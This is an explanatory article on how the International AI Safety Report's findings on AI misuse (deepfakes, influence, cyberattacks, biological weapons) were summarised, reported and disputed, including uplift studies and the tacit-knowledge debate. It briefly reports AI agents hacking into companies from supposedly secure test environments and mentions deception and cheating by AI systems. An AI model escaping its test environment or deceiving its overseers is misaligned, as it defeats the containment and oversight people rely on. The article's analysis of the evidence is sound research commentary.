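# How the International AI Safety Report's Findings on Misuse Were Received and Criticised

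## What did the report say about misuse, and who wrote it?

The International AI Safety Report is a scientific review of what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers and governments can manage them. General-purpose AI means systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report, and about thirty countries nominate the panel that advises him. It has had three editions: the interim report (May 2024), the 2025 report (January 2025) and the 2026 report (February 2026). Two short supplements, called Key Updates, came out in late 2025.

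Part of each edition covers misuse, also called malicious use, which is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, as opposed to harm from malfunction or wide adoption. The main dispute is whether the findings in these chapters were alarmist, too cautious, or shaped by the need for agreement among so many contributors. Few critics respond to the misuse chapters directly, by name. More often they respond indirectly, by challenging a claim or study that the report's writers also rely on.

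### Origin and authorship

The project began at the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The nations present, along with the European Union and the United Nations, agreed to support an international scientific report on advanced AI. Bengio's interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) came out six months later, in time for a second summit in Seoul. Bengio acknowledged in it that, because of the short timetable, the report left out many important issues or covered them only briefly. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out before a summit in Paris, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) completed the 2026 report before one in India.

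The number of contributing experts rose from 75 to 96 and then to more than 100, but those totals include people with very different roles. A writing group, mostly from universities, research institutes and think tanks, drafts the report. Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a research organisation, was lead writer of the first two editions, with Sören Mindermann of Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, as scientific lead. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the writing of the 2026 report, with a team of more than 30. Outside specialists read early drafts of that edition. A consolidated draft then went to senior academic advisers, companies, civil society organisations and the Expert Advisory Panel.

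The report is international because of its panel. Governments and international organisations nominate the members, who have included civil servants as well as academics. For the interim report, Britain nominated its Government Chief Scientific Adviser, China a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the United States an official of its Department of Commerce. The 2026 report does not list the United States among the nominating countries. Panel members comment on drafts but do not write the text, and the 2026 edition describes their contribution as "technical feedback only". In the interim report, members could have remaining disagreements noted, and only Ireland's nominee is listed as having done so. Every edition carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any individual contributor or any supporting government.

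Britain has a larger role than the other countries. Its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, has run the secretariat jointly with Mila, and the British Crown holds the copyright. In his forewords to the first two editions, Bengio wrote that the British government had agreed that the scientists would have complete independence. All three editions state that the writers had full discretion over the content.

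Bengio kept companies out of the review of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the reviewers of the 2025 report, and OpenAI joined them for the 2026 report. Companies are also a major source of the evidence. In the reference lists, an asterisk marks any work that an AI company published or that company employees largely wrote, and the chapters on cyberattacks and biological weapons cite many such works. The asterisks are useful because outsiders can rarely see the data behind a developer's account of who has abused its model.

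None of the editions recommends a policy. The writers aim to inform governments and leave them to decide how much caution an ambiguous risk deserves. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues added that a risk's inclusion does not mean that the risk is likely, severe or in need of government action.

### The four subjects and their vocabulary

The misuse chapters cover the same four subjects in each edition, though their titles change. One covers fake content that harms individuals: voice-cloning scams, blackmail, sexual images of people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. Another covers influence, which in the interim report meant mainly political disinformation. By 2026 that chapter had widened to include manipulation of any kind, and it also touches on unintended harm, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The third subject is cyberattacks, and the fourth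 is biological and chemical weapons. The report excludes military uses of AI, including autonomous weapons.

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report's focus to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They no longer gave bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm their own risk chapters, but they kept all four misuse subjects.

Much of the argument about these chapters concerns *uplift*, which is how much better someone performs a harmful task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have, such as a search engine. An uplift study measures this by giving some participants an AI system and others only the internet, then comparing their results. Such studies are hard to run for weapons because national security laws and treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention limit what researchers may attempt or publish. Researchers therefore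 often test a harmless substitute task, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Such a task can still capture some tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing.

*Marginal risk*, a broader measure, is the risk a technology adds to what existing tools already make possible. A chatbot might give a novice a much better plan for making a toxin, which is uplift on the planning task, but add little marginal risk if the novice still cannot obtain the materials or do the laboratory work.

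The idea of marginal risk matters most for *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Releasing them lets researchers study the models and find flaws, but the developer cannot then recall the copies, monitor their use or make sure that they receive safety updates. The 2025 report described a "high-level consensus" that the risks of openness should be judged by marginal risk, in comparison with closed models and other technologies. The interim report had said little about the pros and cons of open release.

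The last term, *biological AI tool*, means a specialised model for biological data, such as one that designs proteins. These tools differ from chatbots, but the report classes the more versatile ones as general-purpose AI, including AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of molecules. Its chapters on biology therefore present evidence about chatbots that advise beginners alongside evidence about design software that mostly serves experts.

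### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to make decisions about misuse before strong evidence is available. The 2025 International AI Safety Report called this the "evidence dilemma". Measures based on thin evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or make the harm impossible to prevent.

The argument depends on the assumption that some risks emerge in leaps. The writers give the example of academic cheating with general-purpose AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. If a risk grows slowly and in plain view, a government can respond as the evidence accumulates, and waiting does much less harm. Someone who doubts that AI capabilities jump, or that a jump in capability brings a jump in harm, has reason to find the dilemma less pressing. The writers did not settle that question, and reported that experts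 expected anything from slow to extremely rapid progress.

They also did not say which error is worse. As a partial solution, they mentioned frameworks that commit a developer in advance to particular safeguards if particular evidence appears, or that require evidence of safety before release. Bengio and colleagues kept the dilemma at the centre of the 2026 report but gave a stronger warning about acting too early. They wrote that early measures might be "ineffective or even harmful", whereas the 2025 report had called them potentially ineffective or unnecessary.

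OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same problem in 2025. Each released models with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the models would help a novice make biological weapons, though neither had definitive evidence that they would. These releases became an important part of the 2026 report's account of biological risk, which meant that a precaution was serving as a kind of evidence. Adding safeguards shows that a company could not rule out a danger, which is a weaker claim than that the danger exists.

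### What each edition concluded

In the table below, the words in quotation marks come from the misuse chapters themselves.

| Subject | Interim report, May 2024 | 2025 report, January 2025 | 2026 report, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake content and crime | AI can increase the "scale and sophistication of scams and fraud". Institutions "may be reluctant to disclose" their difficulties. | Reports of harm are common, but "the scientific evidence on these uses is limited". | Fake content is "harder to distinguish from real media". Data on prevalence and severity "remains limited". |
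| Influence | Disinformation is possible "at an unprecedented scale". The impact of such campaigns "is debated". | Some studies find AI content as persuasive as human content. There is "no scientific consensus on the expected impact". | AI is often "at least as effective as non-expert human participants". Real-world use is "documented but not yet widespread". |
| Cyberattacks | "No substantial evidence yet" that AI can automate sophisticated tasks that could tip the balance towards attackers. | "Growing but currently limited risks". The effect on the balance between attack and defence "remains unclear". | "Strong evidence" that criminals and state-sponsored attackers use AI. Its effect on the scale and severity of attacks "remains uncertain". |
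| Biological and chemical weapons | No "clear current threat" from AI for biological uses. Future threats are "hard to assess and rule out". Chemical risks not assessed. | AI is "lowering some barriers" for novices and experts. Its real-world impact "remains unclear". | AI can "match or exceed expert performance on many benchmarks". "Substantial uncertainty remains" about risk in practice. |

The wording on biological and chemical weapons changed the most. The interim report said that the few available studies gave no clear evidence that AI helped malicious actors obtain pathogens better than the internet did, and that no study had tested whether it helped with practical laboratory work. It did not assess chemical, radiological and nuclear risks because there was too little research.

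Eight months later, the 2025 report described growing evidence that AI was lowering some barriers to weapons development, and its chapter now covered chemical weapons too. Its assessment of chatbots had changed largely because of OpenAI's tests of one model, o1, after which the company raised its own rating of biological risk from "low" to "medium". The report noted that OpenAI had not tested whether o1 was useful to novices, and that someone with a good plan would still need expertise, materials and skilled physical work to make a weapon. The report covered evidence up to 5 December 2024. OpenAI then announced much better test results for a newer model, o3, so Bengio, the Chair, added a last-minute note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had already gained capabilities since the chapters were written.

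The Key Updates exist because of delays like this one. The first, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, appeared in October 2025 and covered capabilities and their implications for risk. On biology, it added leading companies' new safeguards and a study in which a model outperformed 94% of the experts tested at solving problems with virology procedures. Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged that AI "could soon" assist users in developing biological weapons, but they called the evidence limited and contested. The update's summary box makes a firmer claim, that AI capabilities "are uplifting" biological and cyber threats while also strengthening defences. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), came a month later and reviewed research on technical safeguards and risk management.

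The 2026 report makes still stronger claims about what models know. These extend to "some kinds of" tacit knowledge, which earlier discussions of bioweapons had treated as a barrier that written advice could not remove. Bengio and colleagues called the evidence on actual uplift mixed, because one recent study with proxy tasks had found substantial assistance while earlier ones had found little or none. They left open whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or enables people with little knowledge to begin. Across the three editions, models' knowledge went from unproven to expert level on many tests, but serious doubt remained in all three about whether that knowledge could be turned into a usable weapon.

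**Cyberattacks.** The interim report described AI systems that could complete basic security exercises and break into a highly insecure website, but could not yet carry out attacks that required several steps and some planning. It warned that AI might shift the balance between attackers and defenders, but found no substantial evidence that AI could yet do the kind of work that might cause such a shift.

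By January 2025, AI systems were finding and exploiting some flaws in real software on their own. The 2025 report also cited evidence that state-sponsored groups were using AI for supporting work such as translating technical papers and writing scripts. Without human guidance, however, models still failed at exercises that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. According to the report, AI would favour attackers if it automated tasks needed for attack without automating the matching defences, or if attackers gained access to advanced AI that some defenders lacked. Hospitals and small firms are the obvious examples of such defenders, because they have little money for security and old software that is slow to repair.

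On cyberattacks, the first Key Update gave firmer evidence of real use, as well as a forecast. Companies reported that criminal and state-linked groups were using their models to analyse known weaknesses and write code for hacking tools. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected that by 2027 AI would "almost certainly" make attacks more effective and efficient. In a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, one system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in software and repaired 61%. That result could encourage attackers or defenders, and the Key Update gave an argument for each. An attacker needs to find only one serious flaw, whereas a defender has to find and fix them all. But an attack usually takes several steps, and each step gives the defender a chance to notice it.

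By its 2026 edition, the report had found "strong evidence" that attackers use AI. One developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people intervening at the critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues had no report of a real attack that AI carried out alone from start to finish. They wrote that recorded attacks might be rising because of AI or because defenders had become better at detecting them. For stolen data and passwords, they thought AI's contribution was limited and probably secondary to other factors. In all three editions, they wrote that nobody yet knows whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. The evidence for the 2026 report stops at the end of November 2025, so its findings do not cover the much more capable systems that companies released during 2026.

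**Influence.** Laboratory evidence that AI can change people's views grew between the interim report and the 2026 report, but evidence from real life hardly changed. The interim report described one experiment in which AI was as persuasive as human opponents in debate, and another in which short conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 15 to 20% for up to two months. The 2026 report could draw on an experiment about policy issues with nearly 77,000 participants, in which AI shifted opinions by about 12 percentage points. Persuasiveness also rose by around 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model.

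These measurements record what people say shortly after reading a text or talking to a chatbot, and they reveal little about elections. The 2025 report cited a review of 99 studies of fake news, only eight of which had tried to measure direct effects. It also reported the view that the main obstacle for a propaganda campaign is reaching an audience rather than producing the material. That view still had support a year later. Investigations by AI companies found little sign that people widely shared the output of AI-powered influence campaigns, and only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated.

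**Fake content and crime.** Every edition treats the harm from fake content as real. Bengio and colleagues listed AI-generated media among the areas with robust evidence of harm, and they added new results on how convincing the fakes had become. In one study, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had made intimate images of them without their consent.

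The writers could not estimate in any edition how often most of these crimes occur or whether AI has increased their total number. Victims are ashamed, banks dislike admitting that they were deceived, and incident databases include only the cases that come to light. Some of the figures are also old. The 2025 report cites a 2019 study for the finding that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic, and the 2026 report repeats the figure without a date. In 2026 the writers still found little agreement among experts about how common AI-enabled extortion, sabotage, and sexual abuse material in schools were.

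## Did the alarm come from the report or from the way it was summarised?

Most people who heard about the 2026 report did not read its 220 pages. They learned of its findings from the executive summary, the press release or the news, which all have less room to express doubt than the chapters. A complaint of alarmism, like the one Ireland's nominee made about the tone of the interim report, may therefore be fair to one version of a finding and unfair to another. The findings on biological weapons and cyberattacks are good test cases because the chapters hedge both heavily and the press release features both. The news stories respond directly to the report, but nearly all of them describe its findings rather than dispute them.

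### The biological finding

The first finding is about the safeguards companies added in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. In the chapter, Bengio and colleagues also reported that a Google DeepMind model had set off an early-warning alert, which has a lower threshold than the danger level.

The chapter also gives many reasons for doubt. Some experts think that equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures are still serious obstacles for novices. The one study that found substantial help with proxy tasks comes from Anthropic's own documentation of Claude Opus 4. It tested models without the relevant safeguards, so it is better evidence of a model's capabilities than of what a member of the public could get from the released product. The earlier studies that suggested otherwise were small and soon out of date. Bengio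 and colleagues wrote that larger studies were needed, and that existing tests might overstate or understate the risk.

The "Key information" box that opens the chapter includes the most important of these doubts. The claim that AI matches experts on many tests is followed immediately by a caveat that the effect on real-world risk is very uncertain, partly because of "material barriers to weapons production". The box omits the conflicting results of the uplift studies.

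The box presents material barriers as a reason to question whether knowledge leads to weapons, while the executive summary presents it as uncertain how far those barriers "continue to constrain" people who want weapons. Both statements fit the evidence, but the second is more worrying because it suggests that the barriers may be weakening. A separate page of key developments, just before the summary, repeats the news about safeguards, and the only doubt it includes is the companies' own.

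In its press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report wrote that testing "could not rule out" that systems could meaningfully help novices. This is accurate, but it leaves out why a company might be unable to rule out the danger. Its model may have done alarmingly well on the tests, or the tests may have been too weak to settle the matter. The chapter shows that the second explanation is a real possibility, but the press release gives readers no reason to consider it.

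Some journalists went back to the report and included qualifications that the press release had left out. *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, a Guardian piece carried by the Irish Examiner, kept the "rule out" wording and added that the evidence of substantial help still needed confirmation. *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, in the trade magazine Security Management, gave a full paragraph to the legal and practical obstacles to measuring the risk. However, it described the safeguards as an attempt to prevent abuse and did not mention that the companies were unsure whether their models could help.

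Changing one word can also matter. Bengio and colleagues wrote that scientific advances had "heightened concerns" about biological weapons. On launch day, the AI news site Transformer published an interview, *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), which said the advances had "heightened the threat".

### The cyberattack finding

The cyberattack chapter gives strong evidence that attackers use AI, then describes several limits. There were no reports of AI carrying out an attack alone. AI had mostly made existing methods faster or larger in scale, and had not created new kinds of attack. In laboratory tests, models lost track of what they had done, issued irrelevant commands and failed to recover from simple errors.

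The key information box keeps the chapter's two main caveats, that no fully autonomous attack had come to light and that nobody could tell whether AI had made attacks more numerous or more severe. It slightly overstates the first. In the body of the chapter, there are no *reports* of autonomous attacks, and the evidence is that AI cannot carry out long ones *reliably*. In the box, AI systems simply "cannot yet execute them autonomously". That reassurance was out of date by August 2026, when *AISN #79*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, described how agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into companies from supposedly secure test environments (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

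Both limits are missing from the executive summary. It states plainly that criminals and state-associated attackers are "actively using" AI, followed by a different uncertainty, about whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. The press release includes the claim about active use but no uncertainty. The Office of the Chair added that underground markets sell ready-made AI tools that reduce the skill an attacker needs. The chapter makes the same point but also includes several pages on what the tools cannot do.

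The summaries also appear to contain a mistake. According to the box and the executive summary, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In the body of the chapter and the first Key Update, that figure covers only the flaws planted for the DARPA competition. The system also found some flaws that had not been planted, but nobody can calculate a percentage for those because the total is unknown. According to the box, the same agent also placed in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. But the finalists in the DARPA competition all used AI systems, and the body of the chapter describes no such placing. The closest result it describes is a top 3% finish in a high-school-level contest, by a system that then solved nothing in a professional one. The box appears to merge two competitions. The press release repeats the top 5% figure without naming the competition.

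News coverage of the cyber finding varied even more than coverage of the biological one. The Irish Examiner reported in its headline for the topic that AI was not yet capable of fully autonomous attacks. Security Management and the German technology site heise online did not mention this limit. Below its headline, the Examiner described an intrusion that Anthropic had reported in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group attacked 30 organisations and broke into a "handful". Heise's article, *AI Safety Report 2026*, told readers that the researchers found AI's skill at spotting software flaws "particularly alarming". The chapter uses the phrases "particularly skilled" and "particularly strong evidence", but does not describe the skill as alarming.

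The table shows which of six qualifications reached each audience. All six are in the body of the chapters.

| Qualification | Key information boxes | Executive summary | Press release | Irish Examiner | Security Management | heise online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies "could not rule out" help to novices, and had not shown it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Subject absent |
| Effect on real-world biological risk is uncertain | Yes | In part | No | No | Yes | Subject absent |
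| Evidence of biological uplift is mixed or needs confirming | No | No | No | Yes | No | Subject absent |
| No fully autonomous cyberattack reported | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Effect on the scale and severity of cyberattacks is uncertain | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The press release keeps only one of the six qualifications, fewer than the Irish Examiner kept, so careless journalism cannot explain most of the loss. The loss began inside the report, between the chapters and the executive summary, and the Chair's own office dropped the most. This does not make the chapters alarmist, but a critic who had read only the official summaries would have some grounds for calling the report alarmist.

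### What the news led with

Coverage of the 2025 report was more dramatic in tone but mostly described possible harms. An Associated Press story in Newsday (2025) opened with AI's potential to create "extreme new risks", including mass job losses, terrorism and systems "running amok". The reporters were careful further down, where they explained that models can give step-by-step plans for biological or chemical weapons, but that it was unclear how well such plans capture the practical difficulty of producing and delivering a weapon. The 2026 press release is less informative on that point. The AP story presented deepfakes and scams as harms that were already well known, and it did not mention cyberattacks.

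A year later, cyberattacks featured prominently in most of the coverage, usually in the present tense. The evidence justified that change, since companies had by then published detailed accounts of attackers using their models. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) opened less alarmingly, with the finding that the future course of AI remains "deeply uncertain", although that phrase refers to AI development in general, not misuse.

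Outlets disagreed about which kind of misuse mattered most. Heise led with extortion, cyberattacks and intimate images made without consent, and left out biological weapons. The think tank BISI, in a piece titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*, expected the biological findings to dominate policy discussions in the near term. Security Management covered deepfakes first, then biological weapons, then cyberattacks, which is the order in the press release but not in the report.

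Both also leave out influence and manipulation, the second of the report's four misuse subjects. The omission is unfortunate because that chapter contains one of the more reassuring findings, that real-world manipulation with AI is documented but not yet widespread. The Irish Examiner gave it a sentence. Heise reported that AI-written content can be as persuasive as human writing in experiments, but not that there was little sign of it succeeding elsewhere. Leaving out reassuring findings can make a report seem more alarming even if every sentence in the summary is correct.

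Shorter summaries tended to confuse growing evidence with growing danger. According to a heading in the executive summary, real-world evidence for several risks "is growing", but the law firm Hill Dickinson wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that the misuse risks themselves "are rising fast". Bengio had encouraged that reading to some extent when he spoke in the press release of "significant leaps" in models' capabilities "but also in their potential risks".

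Hill Dickinson also described the report as backed by over 30 countries, as AP had done with the 2025 report. The press release claims only that the nominated Expert Advisory Panel backs it. Leaving out the panel makes the findings sound like the agreed position of governments, even though the United States had declined to support the 2026 report.

### Bengio as Chair and as researcher

Bengio, who gave the launch interviews, is also one of the best-known scientists to warn that AI could end in catastrophe. In the Transformer interview, he tried to keep the two roles separate. Speaking as Chair, he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical" a year earlier and now had empirical support, but he meant mainly deception and cheating by AI systems, which are not misuse. On misuse, he said, still as Chair, that models' ability to help hackers had grown much faster than anyone's ability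 to detect and block them. That went somewhat beyond the report, whose cyberattack chapter lists weaknesses in those defences, such as attackers' freedom to run open-weight models offline, but does not compare the two rates of growth.

Transformer marked two of his answers as those of a researcher. In one, he said that countries have a rational interest in an international agreement on AI, as they did with nuclear weapons. In the other, he said he did not know whether anyone would work out how to align AI with human intentions in time. Neither has much to do with the misuse chapters. Transformer took its headline from a third remark, which it did not label this way, that slow progress on safeguards puts the ball "in the hands of the policymakers". That remark is close to a call for action, although the report makes no recommendations.

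The roles had been harder to separate in Paris a year earlier. Presenting the 2025 report there, Bengio said that "proof is steadily appearing" of risks such as biological attacks and cyberattacks, according to *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025), an Agence France-Presse story in Free Malaysia Today. The report described the evidence as "gradually emerging". Translation may explain the difference, since the French *preuve* can mean either proof or evidence. At the same event, Bengio called for heavier regulation and said his greatest fear was that humanity could disappear within ten years. A photo caption wrongly attributed the call for regulation to the report, which it said had "pushed for tighter regulations".

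Bengio's advocacy thus changed what the public took the report to be, but it is less clear whether it changed the chapters. He has ultimate responsibility for the text and oversaw it from beginning to end, so he could have influenced it considerably without leaving any visible trace. But the members of the writing team did not all share his outlook. They included Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, whose colleague Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. The two are known for arguing that AI will transform society slowly, as earlier technologies did. The wording is better evidence of Bengio's influence than a list of names, which cannot show whose comments prevailed. If his fears had shaped the report, the effect should be clearest on loss of control, the subject of his gravest warnings. Yet according to the 2026 executive summary, current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks".

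Seven months later, AFP interviewed Bengio again, and Digital Journal published the interview as *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). No sentence in the misuse chapters is nearly as alarming as that headline, though events that summer may explain part of the difference. The defence that many people wrote and hedged the text is strong for those chapters but much weaker for the press release, which came from Bengio's office, quoted him at length and left out most of the hedges.

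## Did biosecurity specialists think the biological findings went too far or not far enough?

Biosecurity specialists argue most about the doubts that the press release left out. Some believe that models' scores on written tests have caused too much worry, because someone who knows how to make a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. Others believe that these obstacles are weaker than they look, and that a cautious account of the danger is falsely reassuring. The largest laboratory trial so far, released about two weeks after the 2026 report, found no clear benefit from AI but was too small to rule out a considerable one. That result is more consistent with the chapter's uncertain tone than with either group's criticism.

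Few specialists responded to the chapter directly. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia with about 15 years' experience in and around biodefence, did so in *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026). Turner accepted most of the findings and sometimes went further. The report credited models with "some kinds of" tacit knowledge, while Turner described a "qualitative leap" to hands-on knowledge that had once taken years to acquire. But Turner doubted that AI was yet a true scientific collaborator, and called for laboratory studies of uplift. By September, Turner had introduced a preprint about how far such tests are from an estimate of real-world risk (*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, 2026).

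The think tank BISI, which also responded directly, did not dispute the evidence on chatbots but thought the policy debate was too narrow. Safeguards on the leading companies' chatbots do nothing about biological AI tools that anyone can already download, so BISI thought governments might end up regulating those tools separately.

The other responses are indirect. They concern claims or studies that the report's writers also used, and several came out before the 2026 edition.

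### The case that information is not the obstacle

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) set out the sceptical case most fully. Its thirteen authors came from universities, the Ada Lovelace Institute and two AI companies, Cohere and Mistral. They described an attack as a chain from malicious intention to the release of a live organism, in which a chatbot's advice helps mainly near the beginning. The later stages need specialist training, a well-equipped laboratory and materials that are hard to get, and the paper cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access.

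Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a would-be attacker has a 50% chance of producing a workable plan and then a 1% chance of carrying it out. Perfect advice on planning would raise the overall chance of success from 0.5% to 1%. A sceptic can fairly call that a small change because the attacker would still nearly always fail, while someone more worried can reply that the risk has doubled. The increase could be much larger if AI also helped with later stages, such as laboratory work.

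Peppin and colleagues found no study that connected access to information with success at later steps toward a biological attack. They also found that no published study comparing AI with the internet had shown a statistically significant benefit from AI. In January 2024, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, an American advisory body, had similarly concluded that language models offered nothing beyond what was already online.

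The paper is more convincing about the quality of the evidence than about the size of the risk. Peppin and colleagues concluded that current models do not "meaningfully increase" the risk of an attack, but a small study that finds no significant effect may have missed one. Those studies also tested much weaker models than the ones that followed. By the time Peppin and colleagues presented the paper at an academic conference in June 2025, Anthropic had released a model with extra biological safeguards. The view has lasted nonetheless. In September 2026, *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reported that a fair number of scientists considered existing controls sufficient.

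Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper and Sayash Kapoor helped write both the sceptical paper and the 2026 report. That may help explain why the chapter includes the paper's main point among its reasons for doubt.

Ho and Berg (2025) reached a more mixed conclusion in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI. (Ho, too, was a writer of the 2026 report.) They reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies and found that four of them, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had published nothing on the subject. Many of the other companies' tests were sets of questions that a computer could mark automatically. These made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

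Models had quickly reached the top of most of these tests, but Ho and Berg could not tell whether high scores meant that the models added much risk. One widely used test asks the model to find errors inserted into public laboratory instructions, but a real attacker could just look up the correct instructions. Ho and Berg did consider a low score good evidence that a model adds little risk. The ambiguity of high scores is a problem for the 2026 report, since its strongest statement about biology is that models match or exceed experts on many such tests.

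Yet Ho and Berg did not think the critics had disproved the danger. The tests covered much of the process of making a weapon, and the parts left out were the hardest and most expensive to test. Ho and Berg judged that there was no strong evidence that chatbots could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they thought it plausible enough to justify precautions.

### Can a model supply tacit knowledge?

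Much of the disagreement is about whether a novice can gain tacit knowledge only by working in a laboratory. The best-known evidence that a chatbot might supply this knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025. Test-takers are given problems that arise in virology laboratories and must say what has gone wrong or what to do next. The two organisations tried to write questions whose answers were not on the internet and which a person would normally need experience to solve.

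According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a summary of the results, expert virologists with internet access correctly answered 22.1% of the questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 43.8% and outscored 94% of the experts when given the same questions. SecureBio wrote in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that models had begun to overtake the experts a year earlier, which it had not expected.

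The 2026 report repeats the 94% figure from the first Key Update. The figure is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that o3 was right nearly all the time, when it got more than half of the questions wrong. The chapter also uses it as the main example of a model providing tacit knowledge. Because the test involves no hands-on lab work, it can support that claim only for knowledge that people can put into words, such as an experienced scientist's guess about why an experiment failed.

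This limitation also applies to newer models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places a November 2026 language model among the best performers on the virology test but cautions that the test measures knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack. The developers also left out the 172 of 279 questions that include images. Experts scored 21.1% on the remaining questions.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, that specialists should stop treating tacit knowledge as a barrier at all. They thought companies that rely on this barrier underestimate the danger of their own models. They argued that much so-called tacit knowledge consists of separate abilities, such as choosing between alternatives or working out why a step has failed, and that a model can give useful advice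 about each in words.

They cited a Norwegian ultranationalist who had no scientific training but taught himself difficult chemistry, largely from the internet, and built a bomb. They also cited a series of conversations with three models from 2024, in which they judged that the models had given accurate guidance on producing a known virus. They concluded that models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

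Neither the bomb-maker's case nor the conversations are enough to support that conclusion. The case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes succeed at hard technical work, but Brent and McKelvey chose it because he succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how many others try and fail. He also succeeded without AI. No novice tried to follow the advice given in the conversations. Brent and McKelvey could recognise a good answer and knew what to ask next, but a beginner may not be able to do either.

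A more careful version of the argument came from SecureBio in October 2026. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) sorted the skills usually called tacit knowledge by how long they take to learn. They estimated that basic manual techniques take days to learn with a supervisor and weeks without one, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They accepted that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but argued that the simplest routes to misuse do not require it. As evidence that ordinary people can learn the basics, they cited the more than 130,000 biology and biomedical science degrees that American universities award each year and the thousands of students who enter an annual biological engineering competition.

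Most of those students have teachers and a laboratory, so the comparison with a lone attacker is imperfect. Ho and Berg had written, more tentatively, that virologists do not seem to regard manual skill as a much greater obstacle than the others, and that access to laboratories, which are expensive and hard to set up unnoticed, may matter as much. If so, fully resolving the question of tacit knowledge would still leave much of the sceptical case unanswered.

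### What happened when researchers tested people

Uplift studies should be able to settle some of this disagreement. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks laboratory uplift studies above written tests, including SecureBio's own, as evidence of AI-enabled risk. But uplift studies are slow and expensive, and most of the early ones asked people only to write plans.

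In the first study, researchers gave chatbots to a dozen or so students without scientific training, but there was no comparison group. RAND then ran a larger exercise with 45 people, all of whom had the internet and some of whom also had a chatbot. Graders found no significant difference between the two groups' attack plans. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 undergraduates. The people with access to GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance. Peppin and colleagues noted that one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had helped with both the RAND and OpenAI studies, so they were less independent than they might appear.

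Bengio and colleagues called Anthropic's more favourable trial of Claude Opus 4 a "real-world uplift study", which was a poor choice of words. Ho and Berg cited it as an example of a trial that relies largely on text and does not capture physical skill. They also found it hard to interpret. Anthropic had said that a fivefold improvement would indicate significant additional risk, but people with only the internet scored about 25%, and five times that is 125%. Anthropic had not published the scoring rules, so outsiders could not tell whether a score of 125% was possible. *AI and biological risk*, a review on the AI Alignment Forum, said the model gave novices meaningful help but stayed below the threshold.

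The 2026 report mentioned that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had helped fund a further study whose results were not yet available. The study was *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to complete five tasks in a real laboratory. The tasks were harmless but together resembled the work of producing a virus. Active Site randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

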